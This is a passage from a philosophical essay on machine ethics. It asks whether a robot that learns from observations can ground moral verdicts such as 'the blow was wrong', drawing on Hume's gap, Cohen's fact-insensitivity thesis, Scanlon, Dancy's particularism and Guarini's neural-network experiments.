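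Boyles also considers whether a robot might find moral standards in nature, as natural law theorists believe people can. Boyles replies that natural law theories also face Hume's problem, and that the robot would still have to choose among several versions of them. Boyles calls the assessment preliminary but concludes that the moral judgements of bottom-up agents are "absent of good moral grounding, if not empty of any ethical value".

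Nobody appears to have published a reply to the 2024 paper, and its PhilArchive record lists no citations. Boyles's list of publications includes a 2025 paper that extends the question to hybrid designs.

### Does the argument work?

The claim that bottom-up agents have only facts to learn from is one weak point, since their rewards usually reflect their designers' evaluations. Boyles could answer that, for the robot, a reward is just a number that arrives after an action, and so is also a fact.

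But when the value the robot stores for hitting falls from 0 to −0.4, its program is adjusting a number, not inferring a conclusion with the reward as a premise. The adjustment is therefore neither valid nor invalid. Hume's Law is about arguments, so it cannot rule out that a robot will come to condemn hitting because of what it has seen.

Boyles might then say that a verdict reached without any inference is unsupported. That is a separate objection and needs its own argument. People hold many beliefs they never deduced, including the belief that someone who screams is in pain, and most of these are reasonable.

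The argument also seems to apply to children. Boyles suggests that the usual comparison between bottom-up design and raising a child may go back to Alan Turing, but does not explain why the objection wouldn't apply to children too. Eyes and ears, like cameras and microphones, do not supply "oughts". A parent may say "you mustn't hit people", but the child observes only that the parent said it, and it does not follow that hitting is wrong. If learning from facts rules out genuine moral judgement, then people never make genuine moral judgements, either as children or as adults.

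A sceptic about all morality could accept this, but then the problem would not be specific to machines. Boyles could also say that children bring something of their own to what they observe, such as an inborn concern for others. That may well be true, in which case robots need something to play the same part, and the weight on other people's fear is an attempt to provide it. Whether it succeeds is not a question about valid inference.

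An invalid argument can still have a true conclusion. A robot that inferred "the blow was wrong" directly from "the blow hurt" would have reasoned badly but still be right about the blow. With well-chosen weights, it might be right about nearly every blow it saw.

Hume's gap therefore affects only one of the three senses of "ground", justification. It leaves open whether experience can cause a robot to acquire a moral judgement, which depends on how the robot learns. It also leaves open whether experience can give the word "wrong" its meaning, since nobody learns a word by deducing it. Some naturalists hold that wrongness is a natural property, and if they are right, a robot's observations might bear on it directly.

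Because of the gap, no number of sensor readings can prove on their own that the blow was wrong. They could still be part of a good argument if the robot had a bridge premise and some justification for it. Olson, who also works on machine ethics, calls a version of this the norm grounding problem. Olson thinks a true ethical agent must have moral first principles against which to test the norms it picks up from others, but does not say which principles these should be. Logic does not help in choosing them, since the robot could argue validly against the blow from the premise "people ought not to hurt those weaker than themselves" and just as validly for it from the premise that they ought to.

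## Why a fact may need a principle in order to matter

People who say that an attacker should not have hit someone because it hurt are seldom trying to prove that the blow was wrong. They are giving a reason, and a fact can be a good reason for a moral judgement without entailing it. If a robot's factual beliefs can support its moral beliefs in this way, perhaps it does not need a bridge premise. However, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued in "Facts and Principles" (2003) that even this kind of support depends on a principle, and ultimately on a principle that no fact supports.

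Cohen wrote about justice, and applying his argument to the robot goes beyond anything he claimed. He was arguing against John Rawls, who thought that the first principles of justice rest partly on general facts about people and societies. Rawls allowed inequalities that benefit the worst off, and reassured egalitarians that in a competitive economy these would not be excessive. *How Insensitive* (Kofman, 2012) recounts Cohen's response that nobody can call an inequality excessive without already thinking that inequality is bad, and that facts about how economies work do not establish that it is.

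### The argument

Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, reports Cohen's broad definitions of "principle" and "fact". A principle is any general instruction about how agents ought or ought not to act. A fact is any truth, other than a principle, that someone might reasonably think supports a principle. A fact supports, or "grounds", a principle if it gives a reason to affirm the principle.

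Bertram (2003), in *Cohen on facts and principles*, sets out the three premises, which amount to this:

1. Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
2. The explanation invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, and commitment to that principle would survive denial of the fact.
3. If the more ultimate principle rests on another fact, the same question arises again, but the series soon comes to an end.

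Anyone who bases a principle on a fact is therefore also committed to a principle that does not depend on any fact. Cohen calls such a principle fact-insensitive.

Cohen thought it self-evident that there is always an explanation of why a ground supports what it supports. He did not argue that the explanation must include a principle, but challenged doubters to produce a convincing one that didn't. He gave three reasons for thinking that the series of principles ends. It is hard to imagine anyone citing more than about five in a row, few people believe that there are infinitely many, and someone who had to keep citing them forever would not know why they held the principles they did.

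The last of these reasons relies on a restriction in Cohen's thesis, which covers only people who clearly grasp what their principles are and why they hold them. Cohen thought the thesis also describes the structure of the true principles, if there are any, but he did not claim that there are. He claimed only that if facts support principles, fact-insensitive principles explain that support. A particularist, who thinks facts can be reasons without any principle, can accept this conditional claim. Cohen also denied that he was relying on Hume's gap between "is" and "ought".

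### From promises to punches

In Cohen's main example, someone believes that we should keep our promises because people can successfully pursue their projects only when promises made to them are kept. A spiteful person could accept the same fact and treat it as a reason to break promises. Asked why it is a reason to keep them, the believer will probably answer that we should help people to pursue their projects. If it turned out that broken promises never got in anyone's way, she would lose this reason for keeping promises, but she would still think that we should help people with their projects.

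That principle may rest on a fact too. Perhaps she holds it because people can be happy only if they can pursue their own projects. But this fact matters to her only because she thinks we should promote people's happiness, and she may not base that belief on any further fact.

Another person could start from the same view of promises and reach a different principle. In Kofman's version, we should help people with their projects because doing so shows respect for rational beings who can plan their lives, and the series ends with the principle that we should respect such beings. The two people agree about promises and about why promises are useful, but they may still disagree about a promise to help with a project that will make its owner miserable. Cohen's questions show why.

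*Rescuing the Fact-Insensitivity Thesis* (da Costa, 2024) quotes another of Cohen's examples, which is closer to the robot's case. Someone who thinks that injured people should be assisted because they are in pain must also believe that people in pain should be assisted. The hitting case has the same form. The robot holds that people should not be hit, because hitting causes pain, and the pain matters because pain ought not to be caused.

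Data from the robot's camera and microphone can confirm the middle claim, that hitting causes pain, and could refute it if blows did not hurt. They do not bear in the same way on the last claim, that pain ought not to be caused. A million recordings of painless blows would not count against that principle, because it would not apply to those blows.

The principle is too broad as stated, since it condemns a nurse's injection. Cohen meant his principles to include a tacit "absent other considerations", but Kofman thinks this phrase leaves most of the moral reasoning unstated. Excusing the nurse means ranking health above freedom from pain, and excusing a boxer means ranking consent above it. A robot that held only the bare principle would have none of these rankings, so the principle would not fully explain its verdict on the blow. Kofman seems right, but this implies that the robot needs more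 principles than Cohen's example suggests, not that it needs none.

### The test on two robots

Cohen's second premise contains a way to test any commitment, which is to ask whether someone would still hold it if the fact they cite for it were false. An example with two robots shows what this test can reveal.

One of them, the value robot, works like the 2016 outline. It has seen three blows and stored a value of −0.7 for hitting, and it has no other basis for judging the act. The other, the principle robot, believes that hitting causes pain and that pain ought not to be caused. In the room, both robots object to the blow.

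Now suppose both robots watch a play in which one actor throws a punch that stops short and another howls, and both can tell that nobody is hurt. The principle robot drops its objection at once, because the fact it relied on does not hold here. The value robot recognises a punch and retrieves −0.7, so it objects as before. It can learn, but slowly. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a valence of 0 for each harmless punch, its stored value moves to −0.35 after one punch, about −0.18 after two and about −0.09 after three. By then it is nearly indifferent to real punches too, unless it has learned to store stage punches separately. With enough examples of each kind, it might learn to tell them apart. The principle robot needs no examples of stage fights, provided it can work out that nobody is in pain.

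The next victim was born unable to feel pain. The attacker lands a real punch, and the victim does not cry out. The principle robot again does not object, because the punch caused no pain. The value robot still objects, and most people would agree with it. But it objected to the stage fight on the same basis, so its correct answer here is little evidence of good judgement.

The principle robot's mistake is more useful because it shows that pain is not the only thing wrong with hitting people. A punch can break a jaw even if it doesn't hurt, and it treats the victim with contempt. The robot's designers would have to add a principle about injury, and perhaps one about respect. Cohen thought that revealing unstated principles was one of the main benefits of his thesis, because people do not always know what their commitments depend on.

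A commitment can survive this test without being a fact-insensitive principle. The value robot's aversion to hitting survives the denial that hitting hurts, but only because nothing in the robot connects the aversion to a reason. Its survival therefore does not make it deeper than the principle robot's rule against hitting, which did not hold in the theatre. Cohen's restriction to people who know why they hold their principles excludes such cases. A person who had thought about it and concluded that hitting people is wrong in itself would give the same answers as the value robot, so we cannot tell a basic principle from a habit by the answers alone.

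They also don't show where a commitment came from. The principle robot would respond identically in the theatre whether the manufacturer had typed in "pain ought not to be caused" or the robot had generalised it from thousands of cries. Bertram stresses that Cohen was not describing how people acquire their principles, a process that will involve plenty of contact with the facts. When a commenter suggested that evolution might be a factual ground for all morality, Bertram replied that we would face the same practical problems if a demiurge had made us instead.

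A robot that arrived at a principle about pain entirely through experience would therefore not be a counterexample to Cohen's view, and his argument gives no reason to think such a robot is impossible. Cohen and the roboticists disagree only if the roboticists claim that the recordings alone justify the verdict.

Imagined cases also become less reliable as they get stranger. Cohen admitted that it is "bewildering" to ask what principles we would affirm for adults like us who lived for only 24 hours. Mandle takes this as a sign that our most secure moral judgements are about people as they are. The test works well for a stage fight, which is familiar, but less well for a world in which blows tickle.

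### What a fact would be a reason for

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar structure by thinking about reasons instead of principles. Bruce Russell's *Being Realistic About Reasons*, a review of Scanlon's 2014 book of the same name, explains Scanlon's distinction between pure and mixed normative claims. (Gillian Russell, who proved the theorem about Hume's Law, is a different philosopher.) A pure claim is a conditional, such as "If doing something would be painful for a person, that person has a reason to avoid doing it." The claim can be true even if nobody is ever in pain, because it is about what a fact would be a reason for if the fact held.

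A mixed claim applies the pure claim to the world. Sliding your hand along a sharp knife would hurt, so you have a reason not to do it. This follows from the pure claim together with a fact about knives and hands. In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2020) describes Scanlon as holding that contingent non-normative facts and pure principles together explain particular facts about reasons.

The knife example is about one's own pain. In the robot's room, one person attacks another, so the pure claim would have to be something like "if an act would hurt another person, that is a reason not to do it". The mixed claim would be that the attacker had a reason not to strike this blow. The robot's sensors help to establish that the blow would hurt, which supports the mixed claim. The truth of the pure claim doesn't depend on what happens in the room or what the sensors detect.

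Scanlon's version has an advantage over "pain ought not to be caused", because other considerations can outweigh a reason without cancelling it. The nurse has a reason not to hurt the child and a stronger reason to prevent an illness. A robot that thought this way would still give the injection, but it would look for a less painful needle.

Cohen leaves open whether any principles are true, whereas Scanlon thinks that there are truths about reasons, that they do not depend on us, and that the pure ones hold necessarily. He cannot see how it could be a mistake to think that pain is in general to be avoided. Scanlon calls this kind of necessity normative, but Bruce Russell suggests that pure claims may be true because of what they mean, like the claim that nothing can be red and green all over.

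If a pure claim is necessarily true, it is hard to see how observation could establish it. Scanlon thinks that we discover such claims by careful thought. We start with judgements that seem clearly true when we consider them under good conditions, and look for general principles that account for them. We then revise the judgements or the principles until they fit together, a method known as reflective equilibrium. A robot might need experience to understand what pain is, and so to make any such judgements, but it would not learn whether they were correct from more experience of the same kind.

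### Whether the further principle adds anything

Readers of Cohen's article quickly noticed that it resembled a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. In Carroll's story, a tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but refuses to accept Q until Achilles writes down another premise: if P, and if P then Q, then Q. Achilles adds it, and the tortoise demands a further premise linking all of these to Q, and so on forever. The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is not another premise. If "hitting causes pain" is already a good reason not to hit, someone who insists on adding "pain ought not to be caused" may be repeating the tortoise's error.

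Cohen replies, in a passage Bertram quotes at length, that he only asked why the fact supports the principle, and claimed that a good answer will always mention a further principle. He says he never called an inference invalid or demanded another premise. His series also ends, because the question "why does this fact support this principle?" does not arise for a principle that no fact supports.

That deals with the infinite series, but the more abstract principle may still be empty. A commenter on Bertram's post pointed out that if the principle only states an inference we already make, it gives us no extra justification for making it.

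Kofman develops this into an objection that Cohen's thesis is trivial. Whenever a fact supports a principle, one can form the conditional "if the fact holds, follow the principle". For the robot, this would be "if hitting causes pain, do not hit". Someone who denies that hitting causes pain can still accept this conditional, so it passes Cohen's test. But "if hitting makes a noise, do not hit" also passes, and neither conditional explains anything. Rawls's principles pass too, once they begin with "if people and societies are like this". Kofman therefore considers the dispute between Cohen and Rawls largely an illusion.

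Pogge (2008), in *Cohen to the Rescue!*, distinguishes internal from external fact-sensitivity, and Kofman credits Pogge with a similar point about building dependence on circumstances into a principle. A robot that follows "if hitting causes pain, do not hit" is sensitive to facts, since it will hit in some worlds and not in others, but this sensitivity is built into the principle. If a second robot follows "do not hit", adopted because hitting hurts, its rule contains no such condition, and the facts matter only to whether the robot should have adopted it. The two robots could behave alike wherever hitting causes pain, although Cohen would call only the first robot's principle fact-insensitive.

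These objections show that the test is easy to pass, but not that every further principle is empty, and Kofman agrees that some are not. "Pain ought not to be caused" is more general than the rule against hitting, and also covers burning, pinching and slamming a door on someone's hand. It explains the rule by placing it among many others. A robot that held only the conditional about hitting would have no objection to burning someone. Bertram responds similarly to the charge of triviality, and suggests that the most basic principles are likely to be substantive, for example that all beings with certain characteristics have a right to equal concern and respect.

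Selim Berker, who also criticised Greene's use of neuroscience, has another reason for doubting that principles explain anything. As da Costa presents it, his argument starts from a principle such as "an act is required if and only if, and because, it maximises happiness". If "because" gives the complete explanation, then the fact that an act maximises happiness fully explains why it is required. The principle states this explanation but is not part of it. Applied to the blow, this would mean that the pain makes it wrong and the principle only describes the connection.

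Berker's argument has force against anyone who treats the principle as a second ingredient alongside the pain. Cohen asked the slightly different question of why the pain matters at all. Someone who thinks this question needs no answer won't be persuaded by Cohen, but will have to explain why a spiteful observer who dismisses the victim's pain is missing something.

### Explaining a belief and justifying it

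The political philosopher Robert Jubb argued in 2009 that Cohen had confused logical with epistemic grounding. In Jubb's deliberately absurd example, anyone shorter than six feet is evil and evil people ought to be killed, so anyone shorter than six feet ought to be killed. This argument has the structure Cohen describes, because a principle that does not depend on the fact about height links that fact to the conclusion. But it gives nobody a reason to accept the conclusion. Whether we should believe a principle depends on how plausible it is, and Jubb thinks its plausibility depends on what it would in fact require us to do.

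Jubb adds that beliefs do not always depend on each other in Cohen's order. Someone may believe that we should help people with their projects mainly because this principle makes sense of her conviction that promises bind. If she gave up that conviction, she might also give up the supposedly deeper principle.

Andrew Forcehimes and Robert Talisse defended Cohen in 2013 by reading him as only explaining what a clear-headed person must be committed to if she treats a fact as a reason. On their account, he did not say that those commitments were justified or even plausible. This answers the charge of confusion, but if this is all that Cohen established, his thesis applies equally to a robot with a horrible ultimate principle and to one with a good one. A robot that favours hitting because hitting causes fear, and because it holds that fear ought to be caused, also has the required structure.

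Johannsen (2016), in *Explanation and Justification*, agrees with Jubb that a further principle is not sufficient to justify a moral view, but argues that it is necessary. Suppose someone says that selfish people should try to become less selfish because selfishness can get in the way of promoting utility, or overall welfare. Johannsen says this fact gives the conclusion no support at all without some principle about utility. Once we add the principle that people should promote utility, the fact gives the conclusion some support, but not conclusive support, because other obstacles to utility may matter more.

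This is the strongest reading of Cohen for the question of what justifies a robot's verdict, since it rules out even probable support from facts alone. Da Costa objects that Cohen did not mean this, because Cohen expressly denied that he was repairing faulty inferences. Da Costa seems right about Cohen, but Johannsen's claim could still be true. A particularist, however, will deny that the fact about selfishness needed a principle in order to matter.

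Da Costa is also dissatisfied with Forcehimes and Talisse, who say that the further principle makes sense of a person's other beliefs but do not say how. They also doubt Cohen's unexplained step from the structure of a clear-headed person's beliefs to the structure of the moral truth. A robot's designers could make its beliefs as orderly as they liked without finding out whether the moral truth, if there is any, is ordered in the same way.

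People also need not discover principles in the order in which those principles explain one another. Mandle complained that Cohen seems to leave no room for reflective equilibrium, in which particular judgements can justify principles as well as the reverse. In the comments on Mandle's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka replied with an example from physics. Gravity explains why a thrown ball falls, but we discovered the law of gravity by watching things fall. Likewise, a principle about pain could explain why the blow was wrong even if we accept the principle because it fits our judgements about blows.

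Hurka's reply allows for a robot that reasons from cases to principles. But on his account, that reasoning starts from moral judgements, such as "that blow was wrong", rather than from recordings of blows.

### Where the questions stop

If every ground needs an explanation, the ultimate principle needs one too. Ypi (2012) compares Cohen's position with an old objection to Plato, known as the third man. Plato explained what large things have in common by a Form of largeness. If the Form is itself large, a second Form seems to be needed to explain what it shares with them, and then a third. Ypi argues that Cohen needs both the claim that there is always an explanation and the claim that nothing explains itself. If these claims apply to principles as well as facts, the series of explanations never ends. If Cohen says that the last principle is valid in its own right, he lets it explain itself,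 which he denied that facts could do.

Johannsen replies that the demand for explanation applies only to a relation of support. We can ask why pain counts against hitting, and the answer is that we ought not to cause pain. Why someone believes this is a different question, and Cohen never said it must always have an answer. He left open whether ultimate principles are self-evident, need no grounds, or have non-factual grounds.

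This stops the regress, but it makes ultimate principles hard to justify. Mandle points out that if facts cannot justify them, only other principles can, and then they are not ultimate. So they must justify themselves or go without justification. In a robot, the series of questions might end at "other people's fear is bad" merely because its designers stopped programming there, so reaching the end of the series is not evidence that the last principle is a good one.

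In *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, Ronzoni and Valentini accept that the series ends in a fact-insensitive principle but deny that it has to be a principle about how to act. They defend constructivism, the view that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure produces them, not because they match independent moral facts. In their series, we ought to act on the principles that a certain procedure delivers because it is the best way to justify principles without assuming that independent moral facts exist. We ought to avoid that assumption because nobody has compelling proof either way. That lack of proof matters because we ought not to build a theory on claims that go beyond what we can plausibly know. This last principle is methodological. It concerns how to theorise and does not mention pain, promises or hitting.

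Cohen anticipated this move and replied that "procedure is not ultimate". Rawls's own procedure is to work out what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society. It is built on the idea that people are free and equal, which is already a moral commitment. Ronzoni and Valentini answer that this idea need not be a moral commitment. They imagine three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants extra goods for people with ginger hair, and the third wants equality. None of them can prove the others wrong, so treating everyone as free and equal may be the only starting point that all three could rationally accept.

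Da Costa argues against their series using a theory that philosophers of science first developed for causes. On this counterfactual theory, facts and a generalisation explain something if they are true and entail it, and if the generalisation shows how it would have been different had the facts been different. Cohen's example about injured people fits the theory. "People in pain should be assisted", together with the fact that the injured are in pain, entails that the injured should be assisted. The principle also indicates that this would not follow if they were not in pain.

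Da Costa argues that the methodological series does not fit. A ban on relying on independent moral facts does not imply that anyone ought to act on the output of the best procedure that avoids them. That conclusion needs another principle, that people ought to act on whatever such a procedure delivers, and this principle is about what to do. Da Costa has found a gap, although Ronzoni and Valentini could reply that the missing principle is still fairly methodological, since it does not require any particular action until the procedure has run.

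A fact can be a good reason for a verdict even if the verdict would have been the same without it, so the "what if" question works only when we hold the other reasons fixed. If injured people felt no pain, they might still need help because they could not walk. Cohen mentioned disability but set it aside for simplicity. The hitting case raises the same difficulty, since hitting a person who cannot feel pain would still be wrong for other reasons.

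Da Costa concedes that the counterfactual theory cannot stop Ypi's regress, because any principle that meets its conditions might rest on a further fact. Da Costa therefore turns to unificationism, on which explaining means deriving as many conclusions as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. "Pain ought not to be caused" does well by this standard, since it yields verdicts on punches, burns and slammed doors from a single pattern, but "pain ought to be caused" does equally well while yielding the opposite verdict in every case.

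## Whether facts can matter without principles

Particularists deny that a fact needs one of Cohen's further principles to be a moral reason. If they are right, the pain the robot infers from its recording could count directly against the blow, and nobody would have to find or defend a principle about pain.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* that the core of the view is holism about reasons. Holism holds that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. In Dancy's clearest example, which is not about ethics, something looks red to you. Normally that is a reason to believe that it is red. But if you know that a drug has swapped red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue, and no reason at all to believe that it is red.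 Similarly, the fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting against a law that intrudes on private life. Dancy sees no reason why moral reasons should work differently from other reasons.

Holism threatens even contributory principles, under which a feature always counts for or against an act but can be outweighed by other features. "Pain counts against an act" is one such principle. A justified injection is no exception to it, because the pain still counts against the injection but is outweighed. To refute the principle, a particularist needs a case in which pain does not count against the act at all.

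Such cases are hard to find. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, suggests that pain need not matter morally when a nurse draws blood for a cholesterol test. But the nurse still has a reason to choose a less painful needle, so the pain seems to count. Remorse is a better example. If the attacker later feels pain at having hit someone, many people would see no reason to offer a pill that removes it. But Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, thinks some principles are hard to see as anything but invariant, such as the principle that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an action. The remorse example does not affect that principle, since such a being presumably cannot feel remorse.

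Crisp also objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that are not ultimate. Illegality, for instance, may matter only because breaking a law usually harms or wrongs someone. If so, its importance could vary from case to case while the importance of harm stayed fixed. Dancy replies that the importance of more basic considerations varies too. For example, wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that is no reason to do it.

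### Reasons and the conditions that enable them

Dancy distinguishes a reason from an enabling condition, which must hold for the reason to count as one. If you promised to help someone move house, your promise is a reason to help. The fact that nobody forced you to promise is not another reason to help, but if someone had forced you, the promise might not have been a reason. In the hitting case, the reason might be that the blow hurt, and an enabling condition might be that the victim had not agreed to a boxing match.

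An argument from "the blow hurt" to "the blow was wrong" is invalid without a bridge premise, but Dancy denies that anyone who takes this step has to be making an argument. On his account, "that is stealing and therefore you should not do it" can mean that the act is stealing and is wrong for that reason. A robot could likewise judge that the blow was wrong because it hurt, without a premise about blows in general. It would not need a list of the enabling conditions, but it would have to respond to them so that it did not object to a boxing match.

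However, this does not justify the robot's verdict. The robot with the reversed weight on fear could report that the blow was right because it frightened the victim. That report is not an inference either, so it breaks no rule of logic. A particularist can say that the reversed robot is insensitive to the real reasons, but that is itself a moral judgement.

### Writing the exceptions into the principle

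Generalists, who think morality depends on principles, can accept that reasons vary and try to make the principles more exact. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, someone kills an aggressor to save their own life, and a generalist replaces "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence".

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defend a version of this strategy. They accept holism but think that a manageable set of principles can include all the exceptions. Tsu tries it on promises. Perhaps keeping a promise counts in an act's favour unless somebody forced the promise. But someone forced to promise not to harm an innocent person should still keep that promise. An unforced promise to strangle a neighbour's cat should not count, and neither should a promise from which the other person has released you. The exception "unless the promise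 is immoral" covers the cat, but a robot could not apply it unless it could already recognise immorality. "Unless there is a good explanation of why it does not count" covers everything, but it is so weak that particularists accept it too.

Dancy also objects that as the generalist adds conditions, the result stops being a reason and becomes a guarantee that it contains one. That seems right, but it does not refute the generalist, who can write a principle that separates the reason from its conditions, such as "the pain of a blow counts against it, provided that the victim did not agree to the fight". The relevance of pain then varies from case to case, but the principle stays the same. Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (2002), also separates the claim that reasons vary from the claim that there are no principles.

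So the disagreement is mainly about whether the list of conditions ever ends. Berker's *Particular Reasons* describes particularists as holding that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could account for all the moral truths. Examples cannot easily settle this, because a generalist can respond to each exception by adding a clause, and a particularist can then look for another exception.

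### What wrong acts have in common

Particularists also argue from the variety of wrong acts. A punch, a forged signature and a failure to warn someone about a broken stair may all be wrong, but they neither look nor sound alike. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) defines the shapelessness thesis as the claim that the actions to which a moral term correctly applies have no natural feature in common. Tsu traces the idea to John McDowell, who thought that however many examples we list, there may be no way to group just those items in non-moral terms. Because people share a way of life in which the grouping makes sense, they see that the items belong together.

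Shapelessness is compatible with the common view that two acts cannot differ only in wrongness. So in theory, someone could list every possible wrong act in complete factual detail and call the list a rule. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports general agreement that such a list would not be a moral principle, because it would contain a mass of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

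Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They start by observing that factual information changes people's verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong, then learn that breaking it saved a life and change our minds. If we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first view. People can judge new cases this way even though they learned words like "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that this would be impossible unless the examples shared some pattern that people could pick up and extend.

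Particularists reply that people might learn from prototypes. A prototype is a cluster of features that typical members of a category tend to have, though they need not all share any single feature. The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks the brain's networks of neurons store moral categories as prototypes. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that a prototype is still a pattern, since an act belongs to the category if it has enough of the features. Tsu objects that this ignores degrees of typicality. Two acts can both count as cruel although one is a much more typical case than the other, and an either/or list of features cannot explain the difference.

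Tsu is right about simple lists, but a formula that scores each act by its similarity to a prototype could explain differences in typicality and would still be a pattern in the facts. The argument from learning therefore seems sound if "pattern" includes any formula that a brain or a computer could follow. But the argument does not show that the pattern is short enough for anyone to state as a principle.

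Shapelessness may not be special to morality either. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that we can explain it by general factors, without appealing to anything distinctive about evaluation. Computers can learn to recognise chairs even though no list of pixel values picks out all and only chairs.

Suppose engineers train a learner only on factual descriptions of a million acts. Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the learner has no way to tell which pattern is wrongness, because the descriptions also contain other patterns, such as acts that make a noise and acts that happen indoors. Now suppose the engineers add a verdict to each description. If there is a learnable pattern, the learner could extend it to new acts. If McDowell is right, the learner might fit every example and still misjudge the next act, because it does not share the concerns that make the examples belong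 together. In either case, what the learner approves of depends heavily on the verdicts, since it would learn to approve of cruelty from the same descriptions if every verdict were reversed.

### Guarini's experiments

In 1999, Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), by the philosopher Marcello Guarini, raised doubts about this. In 2013, Guarini published further experiments with a small network called the Moral Case Classifier.

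Each case involves two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom kills the other or allows the other to die. The rest of the description comes from six motives and eight consequences, including revenge, self-defence, the suffering of many innocent people and freedom from an imposed burden. The network receives one phrase at a time, coded as numbers, and combines it with a record of its earlier processing. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

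Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. It learned much better when it was given verdicts as each description built up than when it was given only one at the end. In four of the training cases, someone killed to gain freedom from an imposed burden, which was labelled "impermissible", and in four others, someone allowed a death for the same purpose, which was labelled "permissible". The network gave the matching verdict in all the new cases of these two kinds, 33 of each.

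Guarini then examined what each phrase contributed. The network classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although it had not trained directly on cases that short. When Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless input and kept freedom from a burden as the result, the network classified the act as permissible. Killing seemed to count against an act and freedom from a burden in its favour, with killing outweighing freedom from a burden when both were present.

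The network's internal representations were less clear-cut. Its 24 hidden units, which lie between input and output, give each case a position in a 24-dimensional space, where similar cases lie close together. The network classified a case of killing to escape an imposed burden as impermissible, but the case lay closer to the permissible cases as a group than to the impermissible ones. Guarini suggests that freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden units, and that the connections to the output reverse this.

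Guarini thinks this makes little sense if killing to gain freedom counts as an indivisible whole. The network behaves as though it follows contributory principles, but nobody programmed them in, and they exist only implicitly in the strengths of its connections. Guarini adds that if features had no usual direction, a learner would have to store every verdict separately, like a lookup table, and could not deal with new cases. Dancy's version of holism avoids this problem by allowing features to have default directions that the context can reverse.

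The robot designed by Balkenius and colleagues faces a similar choice. If it stores a separate value for hitting in every situation, it can't apply what it learns in one situation to another. A single value for all situations would lead it to classify stage fights as wrong. To avoid both problems, it has to learn which differences between situations matter.

Guarini's results support the claim that a machine can learn through training to make moral classifications without explicit rules, but they are weaker evidence about morality itself. Guarini chose the phrases and the correct answers, so if those answers consistently treated killing as a reason against an act, the network may only have recovered that consistency. Guarini also warns that results from such a simple network may not hold for more complex ones.

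### Why revising a verdict takes more than classifying

Guarini chose these cases because of an argument by Judith Jarvis Thomson. She asks you to imagine waking to find that kidnappers have connected you to a famous violinist, who will die unless your kidneys filter his blood for nine months. Thomson argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman may also end a pregnancy that resulted from rape. Some people who first judged the two cases differently have changed their minds because of the similarity.

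The network cannot revise its verdicts in this way. It classifies both cases, and its hidden units place them in the same space, but no part of it compares the positions with the verdicts and treats a mismatch as a problem. Guarini thinks this would require a further process that could extract the implicit standards, state them explicitly and reason about them. Even then, knowing that two cases are similar does not settle which verdict to change. Someone who notices the similarity could decide that ending the pregnancy is permissible, or that disconnecting the violinist is not.

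New concepts cause another difficulty for the network. A person who condemns both rape and slavery may see little resemblance between them until they learn about autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, and realise that both violate it. Learning the concept can change how they see many cases at once. The network would have to train again on new descriptions that mentioned autonomy, and some other system would have to work out which cases involved it. Guarini doubts that retraining on every case could explain how suddenly people's views change.

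Explicit standards may also help people argue with one another. The philosopher Andy Clark thinks stating moral rules is an essential starting point when people try to solve a moral problem together. Tsu replies that people can use stories and particular details instead, as many religious teachers have. But both methods require someone to explain what they think matters, and a network that outputs only 1 or −1 cannot do that.

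### Finding the facts that matter

Guarini gave the network only phrases that might matter. A robot in a real room also records the colour of the walls, the position of every chair and the victim's shoelaces, and almost any such detail could matter in some circumstances. As Tsu points out, the colour of your shoelaces matters if you promised your girlfriend you would wear yellow ones.

The problem of picking out the relevant facts without checking all the irrelevant ones is called the frame problem, or the relevance problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot that has to remove a time bomb from a wagon before pulling the wagon out of a room. The bomb goes off while the robot is still checking which features of its situation are relevant.

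Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons apply the frame problem to ethics in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* They point out that the standard approach in cognitive science, which treats thinking as manipulating representations by rules like those of a computer program, has long failed to solve it. They argue that this failure supports the claims that exceptionless general principles cannot fully systematise morality and that people can master morality without a system of such principles.

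The frame problem better supports the claim about how people master morality. A cyclist can stay upright without using the laws of mechanics, but those laws are still true. Similarly, people might recognise wrong acts without applying principles, even if some set of principles correctly covers every wrong act.

McKeever and Ridge draw the opposite conclusion from human limits. They argue that wise people reliably notice the features that matter, which nobody could do if the number of potentially relevant features were unmanageable. Tsu answers that only a few potentially relevant features are present on any one occasion, and that people see them directly, much as they see that a joke is funny. But this mostly redescribes the ability instead of explaining it, because a robot still has to tell which of the many facts in front of it are relevant.

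One solution would be to give the robot a short list of things to look out for. The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman thinks that people rely on "rules of moral salience", which draw their attention to features such as lying. Tsu objects that yellow shoelaces would not be on the list. Herman could reply that promises would be on it, and that anyone who takes a promise seriously will pay attention to what they promised. Tsu points out that a tired person might still forget the shoelaces, but forgetting to apply a rule is not evidence against it. A short list could therefore cover many cases if the robot could also work out what each item required in its situation.

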